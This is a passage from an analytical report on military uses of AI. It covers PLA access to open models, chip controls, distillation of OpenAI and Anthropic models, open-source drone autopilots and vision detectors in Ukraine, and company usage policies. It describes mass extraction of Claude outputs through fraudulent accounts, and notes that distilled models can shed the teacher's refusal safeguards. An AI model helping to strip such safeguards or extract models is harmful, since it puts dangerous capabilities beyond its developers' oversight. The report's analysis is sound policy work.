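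Defence research institutes also complain of uneven response times, results that are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. If a model assigns targets in 20 simulated battles without making a dangerous choice, it could still make one in as many as 14% of battles, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 battles without a dangerous choice, and even those would show little about situations the simulation left out.

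Li Wei and colleagues, though enthusiastic, also worry that open-source components could expose code, leak data or let an enemy manipulate the model. An isolated network prevents the model from sending anything out, but a unit that fine-tunes DeepSeek on classified documents is still at risk if it loses a copy of the weights, because an attacker can sometimes recover passages of the training text from them. The researchers propose federated verification, watermarks for tracing copies and multifactor authentication. These might help against theft and tampering, but they would not make target assignments more cautious.

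### Chips as the remaining American influence

No American company or regulator can withhold DeepSeek's models, as Meta could have withheld Llama. American licences bind DeepSeek only where it builds on American weights. DeepSeek forbade military use in its own licence for the first release of V3, but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such clause. The House chairmen's proposals to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work would affect American buyers but wouldn't change the PLA's access.

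Chip supply may still matter, and McFaul and Bresnick argue that it does in two ways. The first is indirect, through the commercial laboratories that make China's best models. Many of them trained those models on American-designed chips, and the PLA then uses the models. Fewer chips for the laboratories would therefore mean weaker models for the PLA later. A January 2026 letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China supports the link between Nvidia and DeepSeek. According to the committee's summary of the letter, *Moolenaar* (2026), company documents showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support". Nvidia's stated reason was to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its own products.

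Chinese military units have also sought to buy Nvidia chips directly. Besides the sixteen H100s, McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2025 request for a server with Nvidia H20s, for a simulated "demonstration and verification system". A year earlier, a PLA unit had sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or 10,000 processor cores for about six weeks, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the past two years in which academics at the PLA's defence technology university and seven sanctioned universities referred to A100s, against 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend. Reuters could not tell whether the chips had arrived before the 2022 ban. In November 2026 a US congressional commission reported that China's military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips because Chinese ones still lagged behind, according to AsiaOne's *China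 seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

Records of completed deals are rarer. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research but is not part of the PLA, bought two H200s through a Chinese supplier in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan. In January its cybersecurity school had also awarded two contracts, each for seven months' use of a server with eight H200s, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each contract cost about as much as buying one H200.

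Nvidia rejects the argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA does not need American chips and, for security reasons, "simply can't rely" on them. A spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that recycling small quantities of old products "doesn't enable anything new". Nvidia has an interest in this view because it wants to sell to China, but McFaul and Bresnick lend it some support. They acknowledge that many PLA requests demand domestic technology and that they cannot assess how much American hardware the PLA uses.

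Rizzo's reply for Nvidia is strongest on direct purchases. A laboratory that needs sixteen chips can probably buy them through a reseller or rent them, and may manage with Huawei's. But the reply does not cover indirect use, because the PLA can distrust American chips and still use a model that a commercial laboratory trained on them. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, 128 times as many chips as the PLA laboratory requested. A government has a better chance of noticing or preventing purchases on that scale.

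Even so, restrictions could affect only future models, since the PLA can keep the weights it already has. Their effect also depends on how quickly Chinese laboratories can switch to domestic chips. McFaul and Bresnick note reports that Zhipu already trains language models on Huawei chips. They do not estimate how long a shortage would delay the PLA. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

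## Chinese military research trained on the outputs of closed American models

Chinese military researchers obtained the weights of Llama and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, but anyone who can save those models' answers can use them to train a smaller model. The main evidence that Chinese military researchers have done this comes from Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (31 July 2026), which reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents.

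Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed over 60 of the papers, and Jamestown shared its research with Reuters. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes them as openly accessible work from 2024 to 2026, but gives no search terms or selection criteria. Reuters verified the academic literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases. That check can confirm what the researchers wrote, but not that their models worked. The papers were included because they use distillation, so they can't be used to estimate how common the technique is in Chinese military research as a whole.

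### How distillation works

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then picks one. In distillation, engineers use a stronger model, called the teacher, to train another model, called the student.

Suppose both models have read a piece of code and must begin a one-sentence summary of it. The teacher gives "gets" a probability of 60%, "returns" 30% and "fetches" 10%. The student gives them 40%, 20% and 40%. Engineers who hold the teacher's weights can see all of these numbers and train the student to match them, usually by minimising a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

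L_full = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, and in the example it is about 0.23, using natural logarithms. The training software adds up this loss over every position in the text and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Large Code Models*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this loss to train a student with one billion weights from StarCoder, an open model with seven billion.

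A closed model usually returns only its written answer. If the teacher wrote "gets", the engineers have that one word to work with, and the loss becomes:

L_answer = −log q(y)

where y is the token that the teacher wrote. In the example this is about 0.92. It is the same loss that engineers use in ordinary fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the answers. From a single answer, the student cannot learn that "returns" was a reasonable alternative and "fetches" a less likely one. Over many answers, the average of L_answer equals L_full plus a constant that the student cannot change, provided the teacher picks its words in proportion to its probabilities. Training on answers alone therefore has the same goal, but it takes more examples to get there.

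Some distillation methods also copy the values that the teacher computes in its intermediate layers. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) distinguishes these from methods that use only the teacher's output scores. A developer that keeps its weights closed can withhold both the intermediate values and the output scores.

### Why reasoning steps are worth more than answers

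A convoy leaves at 13:10 and drives 45 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour. If the training record contains only the arrival time, 14:40, the student model has to learn to do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. A better record would include both steps: 45 divided by 30 is 1.5 hours, and 1.5 hours after 13:10 is 14:40. The student model then learns two easy steps that it can reuse in other problems. Engineers can also check the steps and throw out records that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

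Researchers call such recorded steps a chain of thought. Cheung considers them the most valuable product of distillation, because reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop. In *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought* (2024), Li Ronghan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a large model's reasoning. One of the five researchers worked at a laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. According to Cheung, the large model was OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team had it generate eight responses to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

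A developer can hide its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024, but others can still train models on the answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The project appears in a second Reuters review, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (November 2026). That review covered more than 300 documents and was mostly about civilian work.

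### Code summaries and social media posts

PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing wanted software that summarises a piece of code in one sentence, so that programmers can tell what it does without reading it. Reuters describes the unit as working on intelligence and cyber warfare, whereas Cheung thinks its number may place it in the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. In *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation*, You, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that ChatGPT does this task well, but that many organisations cannot accept sending their code to an untrusted third party. They therefore trained an open-source model with 350 million weights on example summaries from GPT-3.5, and report that it is comparable to GPT-3.5 at this one task.

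Reuters wrote that the unit used GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code", which is hard to reconcile with the unit's stated reason for building its own model. An earlier American paper suggests another explanation. *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), from the University of Notre Dame, tackled the same task with the same teacher model and a student model of the same size, and the Chinese abstract follows its abstract almost word for word. Su and McMillan had GPT-3.5 describe 2.15 million pieces of Java code from open-source projects and publicly released the descriptions.

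The PLA unit may have trained its model on those published answers. If so, it sent no code to OpenAI, and OpenAI had no Chinese military account to close. Reuters calls the student model domestic, but it may also have been American, because Su and McMillan used a student model that a Notre Dame team had already published.

The Notre Dame experiment gives some idea of how much computing such work takes and how good the results are. Su and McMillan trained their student model in 10.5 hours on ordinary workstation hardware. Programmers who compared summaries without knowing their source preferred GPT-3.5's in 52% of cases and the student's in 46%. With a smaller set of training examples, a student 44 times larger came closer to GPT-3.5, scoring 46.4 against 42.6 on an automatic measure of similarity, but took 30 times as long to train.

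Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content. In work of this kind, a language model might write several hundred posts complaining about food prices and several hundred about football, and the classifier would learn to tell them apart. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. However, Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model, and an open model could probably have generated the training data.

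### Vision models for drones and ships

Two of the review's other examples are much closer to combat, but Reuters names no American closed model in either. In a 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, researchers used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting decisions even after losing contact with its operator. In a paper from early 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Science did something similar with a target-recognition model and ran it on tactical hardware in simulated maritime operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

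This is compression, which engineers normally do with a larger model they already have. Ultralytics, which publishes object-detection software, documents a procedure in which the user names a larger detector as the teacher and a smaller one learns to imitate its internal features. A closed model does not expose those features, and GPT-3.5 could not have been the teacher in any case because it accepts only text.

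News coverage tends not to distinguish between the two kinds of work. The opening sentence of Reuters' story combined the use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's outputs with a figure of more than 80 papers and patents, but that figure includes documents about compression, so it is not a count of projects that drew on American models. Cheung acknowledges that most of the public-security research appears to have distilled Chinese models. For example, engineers at a state electronics group compressed a security model to run inside street cameras.

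### Anthropic's allegation against Alibaba

The largest alleged case involves a commercial company. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign allegedly ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges between them, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models, but it complained that the three companies had broken its terms and regional restrictions.

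Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. A day later, it had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times either, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In July, the Trump administration made a similar accusation against Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot denied it and credited its own innovations.

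China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusations, saying they "lack any actual evidence", in a statement translated by CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably to suggest that there was too little time for copying. This argument is weak, because the campaign Anthropic describes lasted only 45 days and a developer can also learn from an older American model. In talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

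Anthropic can see its own traffic, but it also competes with Alibaba, and outsiders cannot easily check who controlled the accounts. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA later made the same general charge. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and three other companies in September. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

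Cheung also cites as a sign of copying a test led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models introduced itself as Claude and DeepSeek's V3 said that OpenAI had created it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the web is full of saved chatbot conversations, and a model can pick up such phrases from them even if its developer never queried Claude or ChatGPT.

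None of these allegations of copying is against the PLA. But PLA units seek out Qwen and DeepSeek, so anything those models learned from Claude or GPT can reach the military. McFaul and Bresnick call distillation an "additional channel" from American technology to the PLA. This channel probably matters more than the military's own papers, because commercial laboratories work on a far larger scale and build general models.

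### The teacher's safeguards

A student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals. If engineers keep ten thousand helpful answers about network security and discard the rest, the data contains no examples of refusal. Anthropic and Cheung both warn that distilled models may lose the original model's safeguards.

The teacher model's refusals still offer some protection, since a student model cannot copy an answer that the teacher never gave. They help least with skills that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A student trained on a strong model's repairs to faulty software gets better at finding flaws, and its owner can then ask it to exploit them. Refusals hardly matter for Java summaries or labelled social media posts, because the teacher produces these anyway.

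### How much the American models contributed

Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Su and McMillan's student model came close to GPT-3.5 because it had only one narrow task. They cite earlier research in which small models that imitated ChatGPT across a wide range of tasks did badly on requests unlike their training examples. The Shanghai researchers who used o1 warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

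Most of the teacher models in the military-linked papers were also old. InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 both date from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024. Cheung attributes their age to publication delays of one to two years and regards the papers as a minimum estimate of what Chinese researchers can do now. The delay does hide recent work, but it isn't evidence of what that work achieved. By 2025, when the Unit 96941 paper came out, free Chinese models were well ahead of GPT-3.5. A military laboratory starting then could have used one of them as its teacher, with access to all of its output probabilities and without involving a foreign company.

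Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese commercial laboratories. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

### What closed weights protect

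A developer that keeps its weights closed can shut down suspicious accounts, but it has little control over answers that others publish, as the Notre Dame data illustrate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University quoted by Cheung, argues that such clauses are practically unenforceable because copyright covers how a text is expressed, while distillation copies what the model does.

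Closed weights therefore protect better against copying a general model than against extracting one narrow skill. Copying a general model takes millions of exchanges, which gives the developer a chance to notice. The Shanghai team needed only about 5,000 answers from o1. The accounts in the Alibaba case allegedly collected that many every 11 minutes.

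## Open-source software and small vision models on drones

Armed forces have fielded the free software that hobbyists and university engineers wrote to fly small drones more widely than any other open technology, including language models. Some of these drones also run a small vision model that finds objects in the camera image. By 2025, Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The pilot of an FPV drone sees through its camera and often crashes it into the target.

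Ukrainian manufacturers widely use Betaflight, an open-source flight program, for these attack drones, as Righetti and Boulanin (2025) note in *Is Open Robotics Innovation a Threat to International Peace and Security?* Even if only one FPV drone in ten ran it, that would be 450,000 a year. There is much less evidence that armies have fielded open language models.

### What each program does

Betaflight is a program that keeps a drone steady. A quadcopter tips over without constant correction, so thousands of times a second the program reads the motion sensors, compares the drone's rotation with the pilot's commands and adjusts the speed of each motor. It uses no machine learning, and the pilot decides where the drone goes.

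ArduPilot can also estimate a drone's position and fly it along a route of map points without a pilot. Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in June 2025 for Operation Spider's Web, an attack on Russian bomber bases hundreds of miles from Ukraine, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, said he had launched the software from his basement 18 years earlier.

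Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) adds that ArduPilot handled the navigation. It also mentions reports that Ukraine trained an aiming model on old Russian aircraft in museums so that the drones would hit the bombers' weak spots. If those reports are right, the attackers could download the autopilot for free and had to make only the aiming model themselves.

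Ground-control software runs on the operator's laptop or tablet, shows the drone on a map and sends it new routes. Righetti and Boulanin write that the Islamic State and other armed groups have misused such software, along with commercial drones, for almost a decade, partly to get around no-fly zones. They call the program QGround, presumably meaning QGroundControl, which is often used with ArduPilot.

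Despite its name, the Robot Operating System (ROS) is a framework that lets a robot's separate programs exchange messages. One program might send camera images, a second turn them into a map and a third plan a path across it. Engineers can replace any one without rewriting the others, which is why university laboratories share so much code through ROS. Armed forces want the same convenience, and a military version, ROS-M, now helps developers build military robots.

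### How a small vision model finds a truck

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is probably the best-known family of open object detectors. A YOLO model processes the whole image in one pass, while many earlier detectors examined hundreds or thousands of patches separately. This makes YOLO fast enough to process live video on a cheap computer.

The original version divides the image into a grid. For each cell, the model predicts the position and size of a few boxes, how likely each box is to contain an object, and what kind of object it is. The software then discards the unlikely boxes. Two of the remaining boxes may surround the same truck, so the software measures how much they overlap, using a ratio called intersection over union:

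IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover

Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120 in total, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 80/120, or 0.67. If the engineer has set the limit at 0.5, the software treats them as duplicates and keeps the one with the higher confidence score. A separate tracking program links the boxes from one frame to the next.

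A detector recognises only the kinds of object in its training images. The training images for the standard YOLO models include people and trucks but not tanks, so an army that wants to detect tanks has to fine-tune a model on its own pictures.

Joseph Redmon, who led the development of the first three versions of YOLO, said in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. Other developers have continued the series, and his versions remain available.

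Ukrainian engineers build on open computer vision frameworks and existing models to save time and money, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. The report says they prefer small models trained on small datasets, because these run on inexpensive chips and are quick to retrain when the enemy changes its camouflage. One Ukrainian company, ZIR System, trained its target detector on open-source data and uses ArduPilot for navigation.

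### Why compute thresholds miss these models

The computing needed to train a detector is easy to estimate:

operations ≈ 3 × operations per image × number of images × number of passes

The factor of 3 is there because calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as much work as making the prediction. YOLOv8n, a small detector from 2023, needs about 8.7 billion operations per image. A standard public training set, COCO, has about 118,000 images. With 500 passes through them, the total is:

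3 × 8.7 × 10^9 × 118,000 × 500 ≈ 1.5 × 10^18

The threshold in the rescinded US executive order, 10^26 operations, is about 65 million times the computing needed to train the smallest model in the YOLO series. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which is about 6.5 million times what the smallest model needs. The largest model in the series needs some 30 times as much computing as the smallest, and the European threshold is still about 200,000 times higher.

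A graphics card that performs 10 trillion useful operations a second could train the small detector in less than two days, but it would need about 32,000 years to perform 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning a finished detector on a few thousand new images takes roughly a hundredth of the computing needed to train it.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A rule that started at 10^18 operations would cover student projects, wildlife cameras and crop-monitoring programs, and no regulator could review them all. Such thresholds are meant to identify models with broad and possibly unforeseen abilities. A detector has one narrow ability, and its danger depends on the machine that carries it. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system that would require developers to show a model is safe before releasing it openly, but this system is also meant for advanced models.

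### Hit rates and numbers in Ukraine

Jamming is the main reason to put a vision model on an attack drone. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. With last-mile guidance, the pilot finds the target from farther away, confirms it and locks on. The software then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone for the rest of the flight. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module cost about $50 to $100.

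CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is correct for a starting rate of 20%, but from 10% the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. CSIS also says that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. This is largely the same claim, since a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average at a 12% success rate and between one and two at 75%.

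These figures come from soldiers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers have products to sell. A proper trial would compare similar drones with and without guidance under the same jamming. The benefit must also depend on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time. For a pilot who already hits half the time, a rate of 75% would be only 1.5 times as high. A "success" may also mean that the drone hit a tank without destroying it. The improvement is probably still real, because the software solves the loss of the radio link, which causes many of the failures.

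In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told Breaking Defense (2025) that "we're very far from killer robots". Later evidence is less exact, but according to the newsletter Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and reached longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026.

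Figures for drones in general are weak evidence of how much AI is used. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov championed drones as a politician, and his figure includes strikes by drones that a person steers all the way to the target.

Fibre-optic cable is another way to counter jamming, and it needs no AI. The drone unspools a thin cable behind it, which carries the pilot's commands in place of a radio link. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about 20%.

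### Who chooses the target

In most of the systems that CSIS describes, a person chooses the target. Last-mile guidance therefore does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, even though nobody may be able to call off the strike once the signal is lost. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites the developers of Russia's Tyuvik drones as saying that these work in a similar way, with operators choosing the targets and the drones homing in on them. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described military AI as mainly "human-in-the-loop".

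The V2U, a Russian attack drone, may be an exception. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, says it can "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The HUR has examined the drone's hardware, which includes an American Nvidia computing module on a Chinese board. The hardware is weaker evidence of how Russian units use the drone than of what it could run. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, the HUR also says an operator can fly the V2U manually over a Ukrainian mobile phone network.

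Calibre Defence considers armoured vehicles and howitzers fairly easy for such a drone to recognise. But both armies also move soldiers in ordinary civilian vehicles, which a camera can hardly distinguish from a family's car unless it captures uniformed people getting in. According to the company, ZIR's detector can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but that does not show who is inside them.

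Even a detector with a low error rate could be dangerous without a person to check it. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road, and 20 of them are military and the rest civilian. A detector that correctly flags 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones would flag 18 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. If a drone attacked every vehicle the detector flagged, more than half of its targets would be civilian.

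The people who build these drones expect less human involvement in the future. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, known as "Walrus", said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides could already field such weapons but had not done so widely. ZIR and The Fourth Law both told CSIS that full autonomy was their goal. When CSIS published its report, Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so military practice and the technology's limits kept the choice of targets with humans.

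### Armed groups

Small drones also suit groups that could never run a large language model on their own hardware. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) found that Myanmar has had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by armed groups since the military coup of February 2021. They attribute the rapid spread to commercial parts, open-source knowledge, informal sharing between groups and improvised production. These findings do not establish that the groups use machine vision.

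The Myanmar case also makes misuse harder to define. Some of the groups are fighting a government that took power by force, and outsiders who consider the Islamic State's drones a misuse of open software may not think the same of these groups' drones.

AI could still make attacks easier for people with little training. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) lists AI-assisted navigation, 3D printing and open-source design files among the technologies that lower the barriers to weaponising drones. CSIS found that soldiers in Ukraine could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. An armed group would also benefit from such short training, though it would still need explosives, working equipment and a way to reach its target.

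UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project on how AI reaches such groups, with one case study on converted commercial drones and another on the malicious use of language models. UNIDIR separates them because they differ in the computing, data, talent and money they require, so a control that works for one may not work for the other. Lopez Conte wrote in UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (November 2026) that policy had not yet kept pace with the spread of open-source AI to malicious groups.

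### A risk assessment for open robotics

Righetti, a roboticist, and Boulanin, an arms-control researcher, ask what the people who publish such software could do. They describe several ways openness can lead to harm. Most directly, free software and designs reduce the skill and money needed to build a weapon. They point out that making a nuclear weapon takes the resources of a state, whereas a motivated individual can assemble a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts.

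Openness can also make law-abiding users' robots easier to attack. Attackers may find weaknesses in shared code or slip in a back door, as unknown people tried to do with XZ Utils, a program distributed with Linux. They may also corrupt open data used to train robots. Finally, general-purpose robot models that work on many kinds of machine are more "misuse-ready", because adapting them to a new purpose takes less engineering.

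To judge a particular release, Righetti and Boulanin suggest rating both the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences from 1 to 3, then multiplying the two. Their example matrix looks like this:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (low) | 2 (low) | 3 (medium) |
| 2 | 2 (low) | 4 (medium) | 6 (high) |
| 3 | 3 (medium) | 6 (high) | 9 (high) |

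Likelihood depends on how mature the work is and how its creators distribute it. Severity depends on whom the misuse would harm, how widely and how directly. One example is a package that lets a drone navigate by camera when it has no satellite signal. Righetti and Boulanin observe that anyone can foresee its use in surveillance and strikes, but they do not score it. If the package is finished, well documented and free to download, a likelihood of 3 seems right. Each misuse might harm a few people, which suggests a severity of 2 and a total of 6 (3 × 2). A theoretical paper on the same method would take far more work to misuse, so its likelihood might be 1 and its total 2.

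The paper's score is clearly low, so its authors could accept the risk and publish. The package's score of 6 is harder to classify, because the matrix rates 6 as high but the key printed with it includes 6 in both the medium range (4–6) and the high range (6–9). Medium means taking measures to reduce the risk, while high means reducing it drastically or avoiding it, which could mean not publishing. The matrix and the key are also inconsistent about a score of 3. Multiplying likelihood by severity also hides the difference between a near-certain nuisance and an unlikely disaster, which both score 3. The matrix can help a laboratory discuss these questions, but it is less useful for settling them.

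### Between open and closed release

A laboratory that decides to reduce the risk without keeping its work secret can leave out problematic details, publish a version with fewer functions, or release the work in stages and watch for misuse before continuing. It can give the full version only to people who identify themselves and state their purpose, or add technical limits such as geofencing, which stops a drone from flying in certain areas. It can also forbid some uses in the licence.

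Geofencing, licence terms and monitoring for misuse are as weak here as they are for open-weight models. ArduPilot and Betaflight use the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run the software for any purpose, so running it for military purposes doesn't breach the licence. Righetti and Boulanin point to Boston Dynamics, which prohibits customers from arming its robots, but that company sells machines and can refuse to supply or update them.

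Their four proposals for the profession are mostly voluntary. Universities would teach the risks of dual-use technology in ordinary robotics courses. Funders, journals and conferences would ask for risk assessments, or reward good ones with prizes. Conferences and code repositories would screen or restrict the most dangerous material, using risk levels set by the profession, and a professional body would record real cases of misuse. Roboticists would also agree on uses that they refuse to support.

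A record of real cases would cost little and be immediately useful, because much of the current evidence comes from manufacturers and armies. Restricting access would be harder. Righetti and Boulanin compare it to gene synthesis, where suppliers check who is ordering DNA and why. But a supplier has to make and ship each DNA order, whereas one approved user can copy software for everyone else. Restriction might delay the spread of new code that few people have, but it can't limit access to ArduPilot, which is already widely available.

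In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) make a broader case for responsible innovation. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that published the paper, says in a summary that such practices could prevent or mitigate most of the risks the paper covers. That seems too hopeful for drone software, since an army at war has no reason to follow a civilian laboratory's code of conduct.

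### Would restriction hurt the wrong people?

Critics of restriction can point to Ukraine, where many drones rely on commercial parts and open-source software. These make it affordable to use up drones in large numbers, as the country's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, has noted, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. A smaller country under attack may not have time to write its own autopilot, as a large state with an established arms industry can. Restriction would hurt civilian researchers who share ROS packages even more. Righetti and Boulanin agree that closing research indiscriminately would be "very damaging".

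The objection is convincing for general tools such as autopilots and basic detectors, because restricting them would heavily burden legitimate users and come too late to stop anyone else. It is weaker for finished targeting software and the battlefield images used to train it. Ukraine restricts both. Its companies encrypt their guidance software because, according to CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks. The authorities select useful military footage for companies, which can train their models on it only in a protected environment.

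## Company usage policies and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The licences for ArduPilot and Betaflight permit any use, but the companies behind the best-known American AI models at first had rules against military work. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened theirs. Anthropic also loosened its rules but kept two restrictions. When it refused to drop them in February 2026, the US government tried to exclude the company from federal and defence work.

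### How the bans loosened

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. OpenAI then deleted that phrase but kept a rule against using its services to harm people or to "develop or use weapons". The Intercept, an American news site, reported the change two days later. On a plain reading, the old wording barred an army from using ChatGPT even for payroll, while the new wording allows any use that doesn't involve weapons or harm. OpenAI said it wanted to permit national security work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it agreed to help the arms maker Anduril defend against drones, so it evidently didn't think its weapons rule covered air defence.

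On 4 November 2024, three days after the ChatBIT story broke, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to US agencies working on defence and national security, their contractors, and similar agencies in four allied countries. Meta kept its ban on military use in the public terms and treated these users as an exception, so an American unit may use Llama for a task that the same terms forbid to a Chinese one.

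Google made its pledge in 2018, when thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the forerunner of the Pentagon's current Maven platform. It removed the pledge in February 2025, and two of its executives argued in a blog post that democracies should lead AI development. The new principles refer to international law, which permits many weapons, so they no longer rule out weapons work as such.

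| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (January 2024) | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Do not "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta (November 2024) | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same text, with an exception for US and allied national security users |
| Google (February 2025) | No weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

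### Defense Llama

On the day of Meta's announcement, the American company Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned for military users. Scale said the training data included military doctrine and the law of war, and that the model would be available only on controlled government systems. The method was broadly the same as ChatBIT's, but Scale had Meta's permission.

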